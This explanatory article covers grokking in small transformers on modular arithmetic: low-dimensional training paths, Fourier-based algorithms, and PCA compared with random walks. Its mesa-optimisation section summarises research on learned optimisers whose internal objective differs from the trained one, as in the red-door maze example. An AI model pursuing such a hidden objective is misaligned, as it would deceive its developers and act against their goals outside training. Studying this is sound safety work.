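# Low-dimensional subspaces in grokked networks and what they show about mesa-optimisation

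## What do grokking, mesa-optimisation and "invariant subspace" mean?

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training data early but starts to answer unseen cases correctly only after much more training. Researchers study it mostly in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on arithmetic problems small enough that every question and answer fits in one table. At that size, it is practical to save the weights many times during training and look at how they moved. Several papers from 2026 report that the weights move along only a few directions, or that the trained network's computation uses only a few directions.

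Mesa-optimisation is a term from AI safety research for when a trained network runs an optimisation process of its own. Research on grokking and research on mesa-optimisation share some vocabulary, and the two subjects get confused partly because different papers use words like "subspace", "invariant" and "optimiser" for different things.

### A small transformer and its task

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 97, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add. The experimenter picks some of them at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set, which some papers call the validation set. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs.

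The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and before training the symbols for 12 and 13 are no more related than those for 12 and 80. A network that has only memorised its training pairs therefore does about as well as guessing on held-back pairs. High test accuracy means that the network has learned some of the structure of addition.

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the embedding matrix turns each input symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Attention then moves information between positions, so that the vector at the last position depends on both inputs. The query and key matrices determine how much one position takes from another, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then multiplies the vector by one matrix to get 512 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another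 matrix to get back to 128. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the result into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Only training changes them, so they are the same for every question. The activations are the vectors that pass from stage to stage, and they differ from question to question. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

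Training starts from random weights. At each step an optimiser computes the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the right answers on the training pairs. It then finds the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in roughly the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Some experiments use every training pair at each step, and others use a random batch of a few hundred.

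### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, they trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level, with very little sign in the first 100,000 that it would.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to show the delay clearly. With more training data, the training and test curves rose nearly together, while reducing the data quickly lengthened the delay. On a task of composing permutations of five objects, when the model trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data.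 The length of the delay therefore depends on the combination of task, data and optimiser.

The delay defines grokking, whatever the final score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test curve. Experimenters still have to choose accuracy thresholds. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) count a network as having memorised at 99% training accuracy and date the onset of grokking from 95% test accuracy. By these thresholds, their transformers memorised addition modulo 97 within 250 steps and grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Xu dates grokking from 90% test accuracy instead, so whether something happens "just before grokking" depends on the threshold used.

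Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) cites earlier work that induced it on non-algorithmic data. But the studies of subspaces rely heavily on modular arithmetic, where the experimenter knows exactly what the network should compute.

### Weight decay

Most of these experiments train with AdamW, an optimiser that does two things to each weight at each step. It moves the weight against its gradient, after rescaling the gradient by a running average of its past size. And it shrinks the weight towards zero. The documentation for PyTorch's *AdamW*, the version in a widely used software library, gives the shrinking as a subtraction of learning rate × decay × weight, which is the same as multiplying the weight by

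$$1 - \text{learning rate} \times \text{decay}.$$

Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, which makes the factor 0.999. Because it applies at every step, a weight that receives no push from the gradient falls to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps, and to less than a twenty-thousandth in 10,000. At PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, the same weight would lose only about a tenth of its size over those 10,000 steps. So grokking experiments often use very strong decay, and if a weight is still large late in such a run, the loss gradient has kept rebuilding it.

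Decay values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, writes the factor as 1 − λ, without the learning rate, so a decay of 1 would erase every weight at each step. The paper also distinguishes weight decay from an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent once the constants match, but not for Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks weights with a history of large gradients less than the others.

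Whether grokking needs weight decay depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularisation, meaning a pressure on the weights beyond fitting the data. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay, and Mehendale and Chopra saw it in a small feed-forward network trained without weight decay on squared error. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the delay mathematically in a simplified model with no weight decay. Weight decay often causes grokking and strongly affects its timing, but it is not part of the definition.

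### Subspaces, rank, SVD and PCA

A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Examples are a line or a plane through the origin of ordinary space, or a 10-dimensional slice through the origin of a 290,000-dimensional space. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means replacing it with the nearest point in the subspace. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of x is BBᵀx. The remainder, x − BBᵀx, is perpendicular to everything in the subspace.

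The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A 128 × 128 matrix has rank 128 if no direction of its input gets lost, and rank one if every input comes out along the same line. Exact rank is of little use for trained networks, since a speck of noise makes nearly any matrix full-rank. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a more informative answer. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value, from the largest to the smallest. For example:

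$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.9 \\ 1.9 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 0.2, so the matrix strictly has rank two. Its squared size is the sum of the squared singular values, 16.04, and the first piece accounts for 16 of that, or 99.75%. Dropping the second piece leaves the closest rank-one matrix to the original. In general, keeping the k largest pieces gives the closest rank-k matrix.

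Effective rank measures how close a matrix is to rank one, and it can be computed in different ways. Mehendale and Chopra divide each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and raise e to that power. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of exactly k, and the example above has an effective rank of 1.21. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, counts the components needed to reach 90% of the variance. That method gives 1 when applied to the example's squared singular values.

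You can't tell from either number whether the small piece matters. The full matrix maps (2, 1) to (6.1, 5.9) and (1, 2) to (5.9, 6.1), while the rank-one version maps both to (6, 6). If the next stage of a network depends on which entry of the input vector was larger, all of that information is in the 0.25% that the truncation removed. The better experiments therefore truncate a matrix and then run the network again, instead of relying on the singular values alone.

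Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points, writes each point as a row of a table, subtracts the average row from every row, and takes the SVD of the result. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

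PCA can be applied to any set of points. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) used it to plot a transformer's embedding vectors for modular addition in two dimensions. After 1,000 training iterations, the network had perfect training accuracy but only 10% validation accuracy, and the points were still disordered. After 20,000 iterations, both accuracies were 100% and the points formed a regular pattern. Other studies run PCA on the weights, with one row for each snapshot saved during training. This shows how the weights changed over training, whereas each plot of the embeddings shows how they were arranged at a single point in training.

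### The path, the matrices and the activations

A statement that grokking is "low-dimensional" can be about the path that the weights take during training, about the weight matrices at the end of it, or about the activations that the finished network computes. For a two-layer transformer of the kind that Xu trained, the sizes are roughly these:

| Object | What one point of it is | Space it sits in |
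| --- | --- | --- |
| Training path | all the weights at one training step | about 290,000 dimensions |
| A final attention matrix | one table of 128 × 128 numbers | rank at most 128 |
| Activations | the vector at one place in the network for one question | 128 dimensions |

A small number of dimensions in one row implies very little about the others. Suppose a 128 × 128 matrix starts at zero, and training raises every diagonal entry at the same rate and leaves the rest alone. The path is a straight line, so PCA of the snapshots finds a single direction that holds all of the variance, but the matrix has rank 128 at every moment after the start. Conversely, a matrix can stay at rank one while its single output direction keeps turning, so that its path spans many dimensions.

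Activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights. If a full-rank matrix receives only vectors from one plane, its outputs also lie in a single plane. Low-dimensional activations can therefore come from weights that can't be compressed, and the cause may be the task or an earlier layer.

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, reports a real case like the straight-line example. Two to six components of the training path were enough to rebuild a network with over 95% of its original accuracy, while the change in each weight matrix was effectively full-rank. Xu presents this combination as a puzzle. It is partly explained by the fact that the number of directions a path takes does not determine the rank of the matrices along it.

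Xu compresses the weight change (final weights minus initial weights), whereas Mehendale and Chopra compress the final weights. Because the initial weights are random and full-rank, the two methods can give different results for the same network.

### What "invariant" can mean

In dynamical systems theory, a subspace is invariant under a rule if applying the rule to a point in the subspace always gives a point in the subspace. For a neural network, the rule is the training step, so training could never leave a strictly invariant subspace once it had entered. Xu uses the word more loosely in the paper on transversely curved dynamics. The test takes a gradient step on each of two batches of data, in both orders, and compares the two end points. If the difference between them is almost perpendicular to the subspace of the main path components, Xu calls that subspace invariant. Xu states explicitly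 that this is an empirical label for a finite stretch of training and falls short of exact invariance.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses "invariant" differently, to mean that the same structure appears in networks trained independently from different random starts. Schiffman looks in the activations for small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a network's task. This definition does not involve training dynamics. A subspace can therefore be invariant in the strict dynamical sense but not in Schiffman's. For example, if most of a network's weights are frozen at random values, training can never leave the subspace of unfrozen weights, but another experimenter who froze a different set would get a different subspace.

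The word also has an older use in mathematics, for a quantity that stays the same when the coordinates change. The matrix in the earlier example stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 0.2, without turning either. These factors are its eigenvalues. If the axes follow those two vectors instead, the matrix has 4 and 0.2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but its eigenvalues are unchanged. Schiffman relies on this when comparing networks, because two networks may store the same computation along different directions, and their matrices then have different entries but the same eigenvalues.

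In the paper on execution manifolds, Xu describes the dimension that PCA finds in a training path as independent of parameter coordinates. Rotating the axes does leave it unchanged, but rescaling them can change it. For example, doubling one row of an attention layer's value matrix and halving the matching column of its output matrix leaves the network's answers the same but can shift the variance shares in the PCA. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance therefore depends partly on the units in which the experimenter measures the weights.

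### Mesa-optimisation

The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. In their vocabulary it is the base optimiser, and the loss is the base objective. When the network that it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

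The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results are not enough to meet it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but performs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. They say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training has optimised for low error but which generally do not optimise anything themselves. A network that predicted the outcomes of several plans and then chose the best one would meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues use "learned algorithm" for the general case, where the system may or may not perform a search.

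They care about this because programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. For example, training might reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An internal objective of reaching red things would earn the same reward during training, but in a building with blue doors it would make the agent pursue red things instead of doors.

A weaker sense of the term has since become common. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next item of a sequence. They argue that the forward pass, the single run from input to output with all weights fixed, carries out gradient descent on a small model of the sequence so far. The parameters of that small model exist only in the activations. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) likewise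 uses the term when the forward pass is equivalent to optimising an inner objective. This standard is easier to meet, because a layer with a fixed formula built into its weights can match one gradient step on one particular loss without representing that loss or comparing alternatives. Such a layer would meet the weaker definition, but it is doubtful that it would meet the one from 2019.

Grokking showed that long training can replace a memorised table of answers with a compact general procedure, well after training accuracy has stopped changing. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that this procedure turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Grokking led some writers on AI safety to suggest that a network with a richer task might similarly replace a large memorised policy with an internal optimiser, if the optimiser were simpler.

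## What algorithm does a grokked network learn, and how many dimensions does it need?

Modular addition is a useful test case because researchers have worked out in some detail how a grokked network solves it. They can therefore compare a method's estimate of how many dimensions the solution occupies with the number the algorithm needs.

### Addition by rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles and dropping any full turns. With p = 7, the number 3 sits at 154.3° and the number 5 at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

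A point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so representing it takes two dimensions. The numbers can be arranged around the circle at different frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so the step from one number to the next is twice as large at frequency 2 as at frequency 1. If p is an odd prime, there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. Their cosines and sines, plus a constant, make up the Fourier basis, which *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) writes out in full. Any list of p values, one for each number, is a weighted sum of these basis functions.

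Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer used a handful of frequencies at once. With w short for 2πk/p, the algorithm runs like this at each frequency:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
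3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The same matrices add up the results from the different frequencies, which gives the score for c.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question. The weights can store them, and the rest is scaling and adding. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a fixed matrix can't do. Attention can do this, at least roughly, because the strength of attention depends on the inputs and multiplies a vector that also depends on them. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four attention heads formed such products, each at a single frequency. The other two mostly made the existing waves larger.

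### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle one frequency gives the right answer every time, since cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. But the runner-up can be very close. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
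| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 − 0.623 = 0.377 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer. Using both frequencies raises this margin to about 1.60, but uses four dimensions instead of two. Doubling the size of the first wave would have raised the margin only to 0.75, so most of the gain comes from the two waves having different highest-scoring wrong answers. Adding the third and last frequency raises the margin to 3.5 and uses six dimensions.

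The margin is much smaller for larger moduli. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. Nanda and colleagues point out that the same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. A network could instead make one wave hundreds of times larger, but weight decay penalises large weights.

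### Ten directions out of 112

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth showed up in the embedding matrix, but later layers made little use of it. Each of the five frequencies has a cosine and a sine direction, which makes ten in all. The combined matrix from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits could have had rank 113, but ten directions reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. For comparison, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) shows that features which depend only on a + b can span p − 1 dimensions once you subtract their average, or 112 for p = 113.

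Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on those ten directions by removing parts of the computation and measuring the test loss. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.73. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing just those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss sharply, but deleting any other frequency did no harm.

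The loss probably fell because the discarded part was left over from memorisation. Nanda and colleagues ran similar tests on snapshots from earlier in training. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, although test loss hardly moved. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that reverse-engineers networks, describes grokking as the setting where this method of working backwards from a finished mechanism has succeeded most completely.

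You can't find these ten directions just by looking for the largest activations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) measured how much of the variance in the hidden neurons came from waves in the sum a + b, the only part that the algorithm passes on to the output. For addition modulo 113, these waves accounted for about 17% of the variance in their transformers and 12% in their feed-forward networks. Most of the rest came from waves in a alone or b alone, which are by-products of the calculation, so a method that ranks directions by variance could put these first.

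### How the number of frequencies varies

Networks trained on the same task can use more or fewer than ten dimensions. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies were mostly different. Their networks trained with weight decay in other set-ups used two to five frequencies. Those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used five to nine. Schiffman found that the number can also grow when training continues after grokking.

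The architecture may matter too. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained one transformer and two feed-forward networks on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the squared norm of the transformer's embedding matrix, against about 75% for the feed-forward networks. However, one of the transformer's five was frequency 0, a constant that carries no information about the input number. The study trained one network of each kind, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the learning rule, working modulo 31, and one alternative rule produced a network that depended on more frequencies than the network trained with the standard rule.

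*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every frequency. Modulo 59, that means 29 frequencies and 58 dimensions, the most that a function of the sum can use. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number of frequencies to a handful. So whether a network learns a compact solution depends on its architecture as well as the task, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the architecture has this effect.

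They explain that a handful of frequencies is enough because, if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a given quality of margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. Using all the frequencies gives the largest margin, as in the example with p = 7, but a network can classify every pair correctly with far fewer.

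### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 of the algorithm has a rival version. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they held constant, both working modulo 59. Constant attention can't multiply anything. It can only average the two embedded points, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cdot 2\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

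The averaged point lies inside the circle. Its direction from the centre gives half the sum of the two angles, though it may be flipped to the opposite side. The MLP then has to double this angle, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It can build each absolute value from two neurons, one active for positive inputs and one for negative. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because it in effect finds which slice of the disc the average falls in. They call Nanda and colleagues' version the clock.

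The pizza score for c is the clock score times |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this extra factor is 0.623 at frequency 1 and 0.223 at frequency 2, which lowers the margin with both frequencies from 1.60 to 0.51. If two numbers sit almost opposite each other on a circle, their average is close to the centre and that frequency is nearly useless for them, so the network needs another frequency for that pair. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network's embedding down to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The standard transformer got every answer right with three circles. After they had isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

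Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy passed their test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones did. The test is strict because it requires the first four principal components of the embedding to be almost pure waves. When two frequencies have similar sizes, PCA can return mixtures of them, so a network could fail the test and still compute with Fourier waves.

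Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms in practice. They took two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, grouped the neurons by frequency, and ran PCA on their inputs. In both networks, two components held over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza. They also prove that, when each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency, the group of neurons needs two dimensions if the two waves have matching phases in every neuron, and four if the phases are independent. A feed-forward network that received the two embeddings side by side fit the four-dimensional case, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four components.

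This is good evidence that the neurons in both networks receive mostly the same kind of input, but weaker evidence that the networks compute the same thing, because the last 1% of the variance may matter. Their outputs also differed. On Zhong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the score for the right answer depends heavily on the distance between a and b, the constant-attention network measured 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. The disagreement has little effect on the count of dimensions, because either way each frequency needs two dimensions for the sum, and up to four at a stage where the network still represents a and b separately.

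### Other groups

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements that can be combined in a way that can be undone. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form another, where combining two means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on several groups and proposed a general version of the Fourier algorithm. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. In this algorithm, the network embeds a and b as matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and sums the diagonal entries to get the score. For modular addition, the matrices at frequency k are 2 × 2 rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the score in Nanda and colleagues' version.

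The main network trained on the 120 rearrangements contained two representations, one made of single numbers and one of 4 × 4 matrices. Its embedding matrices therefore had rank 1 + 16 = 17, one for each matrix entry, out of a possible 120. A 2 × 2 rotation needs only two dimensions because its four entries contain only a cosine and a sine. Removing the part of the activations that held the 4 × 4 product, about 11% of the variance in the neurons concerned, raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

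Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons test whether the result belongs to certain sets called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5. Each input contributes one of five values to a neuron, and the two contributions cancel if and only if the result is in the set. Twenty-five such sets are enough to identify any rearrangement without matrix multiplication.

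Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both descriptions are true of individual neurons but neither explains how the neurons work together. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the smallest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from these vectors takes the same value across a coset and belongs to a single representation.

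Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. Across 100 networks, their own explanation gave a guarantee near 100% for about half and no guarantee for the rest. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them, although Wu and colleagues say their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' intervention experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Interventions like these are better at refuting an explanation than at confirming it. Similarly, the deletion experiments on modular addition are stronger evidence for which ten directions matter than for how the neurons fill them.

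McCracken and colleagues extend the coset idea to modular addition. A prime modulus has no useful exact cosets, but a neuron that follows a wave is active on a band of numbers that are close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. Bands from several frequencies overlap only at the right answer. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only non-negative integer below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They suggest that networks trained on any group will learn approximate cosets, but they have tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues' work for rearrangements.

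### Which dimensions belong together

All the accounts of modular addition treat a frequency's cosine and sine as a unit, and there is a mathematical reason not to split their plane into single directions. Adding 1 to a number rotates its point on the circle, so the new cosine depends on both the old cosine and the old sine. No line in the plane stays in place under these rotations, which is what representation theory means by calling the plane irreducible. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because rotating both by the same angle describes the same points equally well.

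In the p = 7 example, addition fails if you keep one direction and drop the other. Suppose the network has only the cosine half of frequency 1, so the score for c is cos(w(a+b))cos(wc). For 3 + 5, the correct answer 1 scores 0.39 and the wrong answer 0 scores 0.62. Sums of 1 and 6 also give identical scores, since they have the same cosine. An experimenter who tested the two directions separately would find that neither one does addition.

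Different frequencies, by contrast, can be cleanly separated, because their waves are perpendicular over the full set of inputs. The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network were also largely sorted by frequency. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency.

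But you need to know the Fourier basis to make this separation. SVD and PCA order directions by size, and in Nanda and colleagues' network the waves at frequencies 14 and 41 reached the logits at almost the same size, about 44 and 45. When sizes are that close, a little noise is enough to make these methods return directions that mix the two frequencies. The ten-dimensional space as a whole would still be right, but the individual directions would not correspond to steps of the algorithm.

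## Does training move along only a few directions?

Yes, but this pattern is not specific to grokking. In Xu's experiments with small transformers, a handful of directions in weight space usually account for most of the distance that the weights travel. A random walk in many dimensions also moves mostly along a handful of directions, and networks that only memorise can follow more concentrated paths than networks that grok.

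### How trajectory PCA works

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals during training.
2. Subtract the initial weights from each snapshot, and make each result a row of a table.
3. Take the SVD of the table. Its leading directions v₁, v₂ and so on are the trajectory components, and each has as many entries as the network has weights.
4. Project the weight change ΔW onto the first k components, and add the result to the initial weights:

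$$W_{\text{rebuilt}} = W_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i \cdot \Delta W)\, v_i$$

5. Test the rebuilt network, and raise k until the network reaches a stated level of accuracy. That value of k is the reconstruction threshold, k*.

Some studies stop after step 3 and report each component's share of the variance.

These steps leave out centring, the subtraction of the average row in standard PCA. Without centring, the components describe how far the snapshots are from the start rather than how they vary around their average. This can change the results greatly. Suppose a network has two weights, and two snapshots are at (10, 1) and (10, −1) relative to the start. Uncentred PCA assigns 99% of the squared length to the first weight. Centred PCA removes the 10 that the snapshots share and assigns all of the variance to the second weight.

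*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) used the uncentred version for reconstruction because centring suppresses the main drift away from the start. The two versions gave similar values of k*. Xu's single-task papers centre the data, so their variance shares are not directly comparable with the uncentred ones.

### What Xu measured

In the paper on execution manifolds, Xu trained attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward blocks, on sequences of 32 symbols. Markers picked out between one and six numbers, and the network had to add these modulo 8 or 16 and ignore everything else. Each attention matrix has 16,384 entries, but three or four components were usually enough to explain 90% of the variance in its path during training. Preliminary runs on multiplication needed four to six components. When Xu added feed-forward blocks, the path no longer clearly collapsed onto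 a few directions, and the networks generalised less well with a similar amount of training. This exception is important because standard transformers have feed-forward blocks.

The paper on transversely curved dynamics uses standard transformers but applies PCA only to their attention matrices. Xu trained them on six operations modulo 97, with three random seeds each, both with a weight decay of 1 and with none. With weight decay, the networks grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but not a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. In the grokking runs, the first principal component explained 68–83% of the variance, which Xu describes as essentially one-dimensional. Training stopped soon after grokking, so a typical path for addition had only about 30 snapshots.

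The paths were less concentrated when one network learned several tasks. In the multi-task study, Xu gave networks a shared body and a separate output matrix (head) for each task. With a weight decay of 1, the first component of the attention matrices' paths held 55–77% of the variance for two tasks (addition and multiplication) and 49–65% for three (with x² + y² added). Xu counted a reconstruction as successful if accuracy on every task was above 90%. By this standard, k* was 5–10 for two tasks and 3–8 for three, and tended to be higher when weight decay was weak.

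The paper on global low rank and local full rank extends the three-task experiment to three model sizes, from 315,427 to about 2.2 million weights, and five weight decay settings. The first component held 90–97% of the variance. Two to six components were enough to restore 95% of the original accuracy. Restoring 99% took 3 to 16 components in most conditions, but more than 30 in two conditions with the largest model. Most of the extra components were needed for x² + y². Removing any one of the first three components ruined accuracy on all three tasks, so Xu did not find a separate direction for each task.

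### What a random walk would give

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA finds in a path that has no preferred direction. Each step of the path is an independent random vector. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k of a centred PCA holds this share of the variance:

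$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, and the first six account for 90%. This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical and most of the variation is slow movement from one end of the path to the other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula with a 1,000-step walk in 10,000 dimensions. They also showed that a random walk traces smooth, regular curves when plotted along its leading components, so a tidy curve is not evidence of structure either.

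Without centring, the same kind of walk gives

$$\rho_k = \frac{8}{\pi^2 (2k-1)^2},$$

which makes the first component's share 81%. These figures put Xu's results in a different light:

| Experiment | Measurement | Xu's result | Random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked numbers, attention only | components for 90% of variance, centred | 3–4 | 6 |
| One operation modulo 97 | first component, centred | 68–83% | 61% |
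| Two tasks, attention matrices | first component | 55–77% | 61% centred, 81% uncentred |
| Three tasks, attention matrices | first component | 49–65% | 61% centred, 81% uncentred |
| Three tasks, three model sizes | first component, uncentred | 90–97% | 81% |

The single-task paths are more concentrated than a random walk, but not by much. Xu also ran a random-walk comparison and reports that the grokking runs exceeded it by 5 to 20 standard deviations. In 16,384 dimensions, though, the first component's share barely changes from one random walk to the next, so an excess of a few percentage points can be many standard deviations. In the three-task experiment, some of the attention matrices' paths were less concentrated than a random walk, whichever version of PCA is used for the comparison.

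Ruling out a random walk shows only that training keeps some consistent direction, which is expected of a procedure that lowers a loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a walk has a steady drift, the first component captures the drift and the rest look like an ordinary random walk. They found roughly this pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Xu's single-task results may also be drift plus noise.

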